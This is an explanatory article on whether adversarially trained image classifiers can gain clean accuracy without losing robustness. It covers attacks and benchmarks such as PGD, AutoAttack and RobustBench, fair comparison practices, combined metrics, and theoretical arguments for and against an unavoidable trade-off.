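# Can robustly trained classifiers be made more accurate on clean data without losing adversarial robustness?

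## What clean and robust accuracy measure, and what counts as improving both

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and today it is almost always a neural network. Around 2013 researchers discovered that altering a picture very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, can make such a network name the wrong class. Some training methods partly fix this weakness, but the classifiers they produce usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) put the loss in accuracy at up to 10% on one standard image collection and 15% on a harder one, enough to make robust classifiers undesirable in some industrial settings. Measuring how much of that loss researchers can recover without giving up robustness requires two numbers, clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

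Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each image within a fixed limit. A standard classifier, trained only on clean images, has high clean accuracy but close to zero robust accuracy. A robust classifier is trained to keep its predictions stable under attack, and it typically gains robust accuracy but loses some clean accuracy.

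Most of the experiments use three image datasets. The most common is CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has more than a million photographs at much higher resolution, in 1,000 classes. Robust training on ImageNet takes so much computation that researchers tend to try ideas on the CIFAR datasets first.

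### Attacks, and training against them

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. An adversarial example is any valid image $z$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier assigns to another class. In most of this work, the distance is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

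*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted perturbation limits of 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet, assuming that changes this small do not alter an image's true class. The paper also points out that nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly at any useful scale, since the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and means little without the name of the attack.

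The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the network becomes more wrong. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attacker ignores the gradient's size and moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it, where $\mathcal{S}$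 is the set of changes the budget permits. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the budget. The number in its name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a way of teaching. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that most raises the network's loss on a given image, and the outer part finds the weights that keep the average of those worst-case losses low. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of images with PGD and updating the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that each round of training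 with the usual ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as a normal round.

Both parts use cross-entropy as a smooth surrogate loss for the error rate, which changes in jumps and so gives no useful gradient for training. The best-known alternative, TRADES, splits the loss into a clean term and a stability term and lets the user set the weight between them.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so a network that withstands every attack on that image must also label the clean version correctly. The definitions do not, however, require clean accuracy to fall as robust accuracy rises. Researchers observe this fall, but whether it is avoidable is a separate question.

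### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think PGD would suffice as a test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

The conjecture was too optimistic. Croce and Hein traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any predictions. On one published CIFAR-10 classifier, almost every entry of the gradient had vanished in this way, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.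 Apparent robustness that lasts only while the attack gets no useful gradient is called gradient masking.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss, while the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and relies on random search guided by the network's outputs. An image counts as robustly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. They proposed the set as a minimal test for new defences and said explicitly that it was not the ultimate attack.

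RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of this, lists each classifier's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest robust accuracy any attack has achieved. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers on which AutoAttack can be expected to work, so the network must have usable gradients, give the same answer every time, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. They also flag an entry when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reached, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients and should not beat attacks that do. The maintainers invite adaptive attacks, which are built for one particular defence, both for such cases and to stop designers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack.

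### The cost in one matched experiment

To measure how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness, one needs classifiers that are otherwise identical. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same network, an 18-layer ResNet with about 11 million weights, five times on CIFAR-10, changing only the budget of the training attack. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at a test budget of 8/255.

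| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard classifier) | 95.09% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 7.12% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |

Full adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points here and raises robust accuracy by 43 points under PGD, or 31 under AutoAttack. The first increases in perturbation size lose the least clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained. Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by twenty under PGD, though most of that gain disappears under AutoAttack.

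These figures should be compared only with one another. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also applied plain adversarial training to an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack. Their AutoAttack accuracy is 15 points higher than Hou and Liu's and their clean accuracy about one point lower, with nominally the same method. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network that had done best against PGD during training, which may account for part of the difference. The gap between accuracy under the two attacks is also unusually large in the table, at almost 12 points in the bottom row. Bartoldson and colleagues report a gap of about one point between a 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack for classifiers of the kind they train. Almost any new method would look like an improvement if its AutoAttack accuracy were compared with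 the 31.29%.

### Moving along the frontier, and moving it

The accuracy-robustness frontier is the set of best pairs of clean and robust accuracy achievable for a given network, dataset and amount of compute. The rows of the table trace the part of this frontier that plain adversarial training can reach. Moving from the bottom row to the one above halves the perturbation budget used in training, which adds 4.4 points of clean accuracy and removes 6.5 points of robust accuracy under PGD, or 4.5 under AutoAttack. This adjustment only requires changing one number in the training script, so a new method has to offer a better trade-off.

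Suppose a method reaches 88% clean accuracy and 37% robust accuracy under PGD in Hou and Liu's set-up. Compared with the bottom row, it gains four points of clean accuracy for a seemingly tolerable loss of robustness. A straight line between the last two rows passes through 37.3% robust accuracy at 88% clean accuracy, so the method has only moved along the frontier. To move the frontier, it would need clearly more than 37.3% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* similarly aimed for better clean accuracy at a chosen level of robustness.

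The test budget matters as well. When Hou and Liu attacked the same classifiers with PGD at 4/255, those trained at 4/255 reached 65.51% accuracy and those trained at 8/255 reached 65.71%. At that test budget, the 4.4-point gain in clean accuracy came with a loss of only 0.2 points in robust accuracy. A method that appears to lose no robustness at a small test budget may lose considerably more at a larger one.

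Raising the perturbation budget used in training can give plain adversarial training part of the advantage of TRADES, a well-known alternative. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using a strong mixture of attacks that included parts of AutoAttack. At the usual training budget of 8/255, TRADES had the higher robust accuracy, 51.91% to 50.80%. With a training budget of 9.6/255, plain adversarial training reached 51.81%, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of TRADES, 83.60% to 82.74%. With half a million extra training images, the same adjustment closed much less of the gap.

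### Three tests for a claimed gain

A claim to have improved the trade-off should therefore show that clean and robust accuracy both compare well with those of a matched baseline that had the same data and compute, with robust accuracy measured under a strong attack.

A matched baseline uses the same network, training code and small tricks as the new method. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging, which replaces a network's final weights with a running average over training, added 1.41 points of robust accuracy to the plain method. If a new method uses weight averaging and its baseline does not, the comparison includes that gain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair to compare the plain form of their method with rivals that use such tricks, so they rebuilt it on the code of a leading competitor, ReBAT. Results also vary by chance between runs. Over ten runs of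 one unchanged baseline, Gowal and colleagues found a spread of ±0.23 points in robust accuracy and ±1.20 in clean accuracy. A half-point gain in clean accuracy from a single run is therefore not evidence of improvement, and many of the disputed gains are about that size.

Weak attacks inflate robust accuracy, and by more for some methods than others. One large network that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART, another surrogate loss, scored 71.08% against PGD-20 and 60.63% against their stronger attacks. Hou and Liu's proposed network, which receives the expected budget as an extra input, scores higher than the classifier in the bottom row of the table under PGD (45.16% to 43.10%) but lower under AutoAttack (25.28% to 31.29%). When the ranking changes like this, only the stronger attack can show which classifier is more robust. AutoAttack is the minimum acceptable test, and an adaptive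 attack is better when the defence is unusual.

More data or compute tends to raise both clean and robust accuracy without any change of method. Half a million extra images raised Gowal and colleagues' plain baseline from 84.85% to 90.93% clean and from 50.80% to 58.41% robust, a larger gain than most new losses achieve. Hou and Liu's larger network, a WideResNet, scored 2.3 clean points and 6.2 AutoAttack points higher than the small one at the same training budget. Such gains may be the most useful ones for someone who wants a better classifier, but they don't show whether a new loss or training scheme works. Leaderboard comparisons need the same caution. An April 2026 copy of RobustBench lists the original method of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and its top entry at 93.68% and 73.71%. The top entry also used 300 million synthetic training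 images and a much larger network.

### Why one score is not enough

Many papers combine clean and robust accuracy into one number, most simply by taking their mean. The mean gives equal weight to a point of either, so it can rise when a method only trades one for the other. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-100 experiments with the small network, halving the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy from 55.62% to 61.08% and cut robust accuracy under PGD from 20.10% to 15.93%, which raised the mean from 37.9 to 38.5. Their standard classifier, which labels 75.42% of clean images correctly and practically none under attack, has a mean of 37.7, almost the same as the classifier trained at 8/255.

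The harmonic mean guards against this. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used it under the name Harmonic Robustness Score, on the grounds that it reflects a very low value in either number better than the ordinary mean does. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced the same formula as the Natural-Robustness Ratio, or NRR. With $C$ for clean and $R$ for robust accuracy,

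$$\mathrm{NRR} = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

On the CIFAR-100 example, NRR drops from 29.5 to 25.3 when the budget is halved, and it is nearly zero for the standard classifier. But NRR is itself biased toward robust accuracy. Differentiating the formula shows that a small gain in $R$ raises NRR $(C/R)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in $C$. At 83.5% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy, typical values for a small network on CIFAR-10, that factor is 2.8. A method could therefore lose more than two clean points for every robust point it gained and still have a higher NRR.

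Wang and colleagues report both the mean and NRR. Compared with plain adversarial training with weight averaging, their method raises the mean by 0.5 points and NRR by 1.1, but clean accuracy falls slightly, from 83.50% to 82.76%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 49.89% to 51.65%. The comparison that supports their claim is with ReBAT, the competitor whose code they built on, where their method improves clean accuracy by 0.67 points and robust accuracy by 0.93.

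The mean and NRR can also rank two methods differently. In the same comparison, ReBAT, at 82.09% clean and 50.72% robust, has the higher NRR, while a method that combines weight averaging with distillation (training one network on the outputs of others), at 84.06% and 49.82%, has the higher mean. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' basic method has the best mean of ten methods but the best result on neither measure. One method is 2.2 points higher on clean accuracy, and a different one is 0.8 points higher under AutoAttack. None of the other nine beats it on both, so it may well be a good compromise, but a reader could not tell from the mean alone how it balances clean and robust accuracy.

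## Proofs that robustness must cost accuracy, and proofs that it need not

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but experiments alone cannot show whether a better method would avoid the loss, so several groups have looked for proofs. Some proofs describe a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Others give conditions under which a classifier with both properties must exist, or trace the loss to a shortage of training data. The proofs start from different assumptions about images and labels, so they do not contradict one another, but researchers dispute which assumptions fit real photographs.

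### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

The best-known argument for an unavoidable cost comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a problem with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, in which each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

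The first feature is strong and agrees with the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the other $d$ features is weak and normally distributed with mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. One weak feature alone barely helps predict the class, but the average of all $d$ has mean $\eta y$ and a variance of only $1/d$. A classifier that ignores the strong feature and takes the sign of this average is therefore more than 99% accurate once $\eta$ reaches $3/\sqrt{d}$.

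An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta$ can reverse this evidence by subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak feature, which moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, the mean for the opposite class. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls below 1%. With 3,072 weak features, the number of colour values in a CIFAR image, $\eta$ is about 0.054, so the attacker shifts each feature by only about a ninth of its standard deviation.

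No cleverer classifier escapes. The theorem states that if clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against any attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ or more. The proof works by matching attacked inputs to clean ones. Take an attacked input of class $+1$ whose strong feature is right. Its strong feature points to $+1$ and its weak features now point to $-1$. A clean input of class $-1$ whose strong feature happens to be wrong has exactly the same distribution. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so whatever share of the attacked inputs it gets right, it must get the same share of the matching clean inputs wrong. Write $e_1$ for the clean errors on inputs whose strong feature is wrong and $e_2$ for the rest. Accuracy under this attack is then

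$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e_1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e_2$$

and since $e_1 + e_2$ is at most $\delta$, the bound follows.

With $p = 0.95$, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% on both, because a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of a feature equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Raising clean accuracy from this 95% to 99% therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

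More data would not help, since the theorem concerns the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also worked out how training affects a simple linear classifier in this problem. Ordinary training ends above 99% clean and below 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and ends at $p$ on both measures. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. This is modest support, because a linear classifier of digits is very different from a deep network trained on photographs.

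Two theorems from late 2026 extend the argument. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that reads labelled examples and then classifies a new input, where the classes are again overlapping normal distributions. Adversarial training leaves a fixed excess of clean errors for any budget above zero, even with unlimited data, except in one special case. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies hard examples, whose signal $\eta$ is smaller than the budget. As the number of hard examples in adversarial training grows, clean accuracy on hard test examples rises and robust accuracy on them falls. Both accuracies fall on inputs whose signal exceeds the budget. The accuracy lost to adversarial training therefore depends partly on which images are in the training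 set, and that selection can be changed.

### Alternating classes on a line

A trade-off can exist without random noise. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the input fully determines the label. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class alternates every $\varepsilon$, starting with negative. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly makes no clean errors. But every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can always push it across, and robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is also 50%, because no attacker can change its prediction, and no classifier does better on this measure.

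For any classifier, robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. In the example, the perfect classifier has a clean error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, while the constant classifier has a clean error of ½ and a boundary error of 0. Zhang and colleagues built the TRADES loss on this split.

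*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on an earlier proof that adversarial training is equivalent to minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty, the "nonlocal total variation", which in effect measures the extent of the decision boundary. Where the true classes alternate over short distances, this penalty pushes training towards a simpler, less accurate decision boundary.

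The weakness of the interval example as a model of photographs is that moving an input by $\varepsilon$ can change its correct label. Much the same happens in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, where the weak features outweigh the strong one after the attack, and even someone who knew the whole distribution would almost always choose the wrong class. The usual limits on changes to images are meant to be too small to alter the correct label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, arguing that people hardly notice such changes, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier (though people do mislabel some attacked images).

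Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated the objection. On some benchmarks, people score lower than the best networks, possibly because the networks use brittle cues that people ignore. Even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, current networks might get their last few points of clean accuracy from such cues, and robust training would then remove those points.

### Separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether real classes are close enough together for these proofs to apply. It also proved that if any two images from different classes differ by at least $2r$, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly and keeps its answer under every change of up to $r$.

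They prove this by constructing the classifier. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all images that belong to class $i$. The classifier computes the distance from its input to each class and picks the nearest:

$$f(x)_i = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\left(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\right), \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f(x)_i$$

An image of class $y$ is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so a classifier that picks the nearest class gives the same answer. The classifier's scores also change by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. Yang and colleagues think robust training should aim for this property, called local Lipschitzness.

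Their measurements use the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

| Dataset | Budget | Separation needed (twice the budget) | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
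|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They first removed three of the 73,257 training images from SVHN, and a few duplicates and noisy pictures from Restricted ImageNet. Siedel, Vock and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 measurement on the combined training and test sets in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) and found a separation of 0.2118, or 54/255. Half of that is 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

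On this view, the earlier proofs are sound but apply to the wrong kind of data. The classes touch in the interval example, and they overlap in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normally distributed features can take any value. Their theorem also requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the gap between the class means, while the usual budgets for images are several times smaller than the measured gaps between classes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

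### What separation leaves open

That conclusion goes further than the measurements allow, because the theorem concerns every image a class could contain, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect near-identical images with different labels to be so rare that they hardly ever appear in a test set.

One of their own controls, in which they gave the images random labels and measured the distances again, raises a more serious doubt. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and the smallest between a test image and a differently labelled training image fell from 0.220 to 0.098. They took the drop as evidence that real classes are unusually far apart, although the average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image barely changed, from 0.479 to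 0.476. Both new minimum distances are still above the 0.062 that the theorem requires, so randomly labelled CIFAR-10 also passes the separation test, even though nobody could train a classifier to predict random labels on new images. Almost any two photographs differ substantially in at least one of 3,072 colour values, so a large distance of this kind is weak evidence that the classes are learnable.

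The construction also needs the distance to the set of all possible cats or trucks, but a programmer has only the training images. Measuring the distance to those images instead gives a nearest-neighbour rule, which the theorem does not guarantee will label new images correctly.

To show that ordinary networks can at least represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, Yang and colleagues trained one with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget (the paper's main attack is PGD with ten steps). This counts against Nakkiran's explanation, summarised in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, that robust classifiers have to be more complex than merely accurate ones, so a family of classifiers that is too simple must lose accuracy to become robust. The network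 was evidently complex enough to fit all 60,000 images, but the experiment did not test it on images it had not seen.

When they trained the same architecture in the proper way, on the training images alone, most of the loss appeared between training and test.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy (PGD-10), training images | Robust accuracy (PGD-10), test images |
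|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The adversarially trained network is accurate and robust on its training images but fails to generalise this to new ones. If poor generalisation is the cause, a general remedy for overfitting should raise both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With the strongest TRADES setting on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. A milder TRADES setting on SVHN gained more, with clean accuracy rising from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Adding dropout to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 1.7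 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest differences mean little. The best clean accuracy from robust training with dropout on CIFAR-10 was 86.43%, still more than seven points below the standard network's.

Siedel and colleagues tested the separation argument on random noise. On CIFAR-10, training with uniform noise of up to 0.01 per colour value gave the highest clean accuracy of the noise levels they tried. Random noise is much easier to withstand than an attack, so this result shows only that a classifier can gain some robustness without losing clean accuracy.

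A robust classifier can also be hard to learn from separated data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for one family of problems in which a perfect and robust linear classifier exists. The number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number needed to learn an accurate one does not depend on the number of features.

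### Too few training images

This points to a third explanation, in which a classifier with high clean and robust accuracy exists but the training set is too small for training to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already measured the shortage in a very simple Gaussian model with two classes, centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ in $d$ dimensions. A typical coordinate of $\theta^*$ has size about 1, while the noise $\sigma$ in each coordinate may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level, each coordinate of an example is mostly noise when $d$ is large.

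A single training example is nevertheless enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The slight agreement between these weights and a new input adds up over $d$ coordinates, while the noise largely cancels.

Against an attacker the noise in the weights no longer cancels. With budget $\varepsilon$, an attacker can lower the score of a linear classifier by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the learner averages $n$ examples, the correct class has a typical score of about $d$, and the absolute weights add up to roughly $d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for as long as noise dominates. The classifier withstands the attack only if

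$$\varepsilon\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

up to a constant. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this number of examples suffices, and that no learning method of any kind can do with many fewer. Below about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, robust accuracy is essentially no better than a coin toss. With so little data, the learner's best estimate of the class centre has small coordinates, small enough for the attacker to subtract. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only the training data. For an input the size of a CIFAR image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, though the theorem leaves the constants open.

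The penalty depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each feature to the nearer of the two undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is again enough. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need about $\sqrt{d}$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to a network for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, and the network reached good robust accuracy with far fewer training images. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

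These results explain low robust accuracy better than they explain lost clean accuracy. In the Gaussian model, a learner with enough data finds $\theta^*$, which is the best choice for both clean and attacked inputs, and the proof does not require clean accuracy to fall along the way. Consistent with this, clean accuracy in the same paper's SVHN experiments levelled off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to the amount of training data. Wang and colleagues later extended the Gaussian model and proved that roughly $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples can close the gap between standard and robust generalisation.

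### Correct examples that raise clean error

A shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues studied linear regression, predicting a number $x^\top\theta^*$ from an input $x$. The data contain no noise, and the true $\theta^*$ is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, which removes every cause of a trade-off discussed so far. There are more parameters than examples, so many parameter settings fit the training data, and training selects the one with the smallest norm. Large neural networks can also fit their training data in many ways, and the training procedure selects among them.

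Adding a correctly labelled example can increase a model's error on clean inputs, as a linear model with three parameters shows. Suppose the true parameters are $(1, 0, \theta_3)$ and the only training example reveals the third. The smallest solution that fits is $(0, 0, \theta_3)$. After adding such an example, with input $(1, 1, 0)$ and value 1, the smallest solution that fits both is $(½, ½, \theta_3)$. The error in the first parameter has halved, but the second, which was right, is now wrong by ½. If test inputs have variance 1 along the first direction and 10 along the second, the expected squared error on clean inputs rises from 1 to $(1+10)/4 = 2.75$.

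The general theorem gives the improvement in clean error from extra examples as

$$v^\top\Sigma v + 2w^\top\Sigma v$$

where $v$ is the part of $\theta^*$ that the extra examples newly determine, $w$ is the part that stays undetermined, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. The first term is never negative. The second can be, and when it outweighs the first, the extra examples do harm. The harm disappears if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the data determine every parameter.

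In adversarial training, the extra examples are attacked copies of the training images with the correct labels. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the likely effect by fitting a smooth curve to a few points on a staircase. The standard fit is nearly a straight line and has a small error. Forcing the curve to be flat around each training point makes it match the individual steps there, but it swings far off where training points are scarce. By analogy, a network might learn fine detail around its training images at the expense of the broad pattern that determines the labels of most test images.

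Their remedy, robust self-training, first trains a standard classifier and uses it to label a large stock of unlabelled images. It then trains a robust classifier on both the original and the newly labelled images, which keeps the robust classifier's predictions close to those of the standard one. For noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, they proved that the resulting model has no more clean error than the standard solution and that its robust error equals its clean error, so the trade-off disappears in that setting.

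On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks shrinks when both train with extra unlabelled images. With half a million of these images, plain adversarial training went from 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy to 91.8% and 58.5%, under a 20-step projected-gradient attack. TRADES went from 84.0% and 55.4% to 89.7% and 63.1%. The extra images alone do not explain these gains, since another robust method that used the same images reached only 83.2% and 56.5%. A standard network that also used the unlabelled images, which is the fair comparison for clean accuracy, scored 96.4%. The clean gap for plain adversarial training therefore narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

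### Images that people label differently

The separation theorem and the regression result both assume that each image has one correct label. Some small photographs are ambiguous, such as one of a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog seen from behind. Even the best possible classifier sometimes gets such images wrong, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. If an image has a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, the best classifier answers "cat" and has a 30% chance of being wrong.

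Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that robustness increases the Bayes error. A robust classifier must give the same answer for every image in a neighbourhood, so Zhang and Sun average the class probabilities over each neighbourhood, which mixes the classes further near their borders. They estimate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. Certified accuracy counts only images for which a mathematical check has shown that no permitted attack can succeed. The best certified result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

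The idea is plausible, but the number is doubtful. Zhang and Sun present it as a limit for any classifier, yet the top classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and a classifier that withstands perturbations of that size also withstands smaller ones. For the limit to hold, AutoAttack would have to miss successful attacks on at least 6% of the test images. The problem more likely lies in the estimated class probabilities. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of the Bayes error.

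In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) instead used human labels from CIFAR-10H, in which between 47 and 63 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images (*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*). An image's label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 90% choose cat, the official label, and 10% choose dog, the label uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2. An even split between the two gives 1, and the maximum of 2 occurs when everyone chooses the same alternative.

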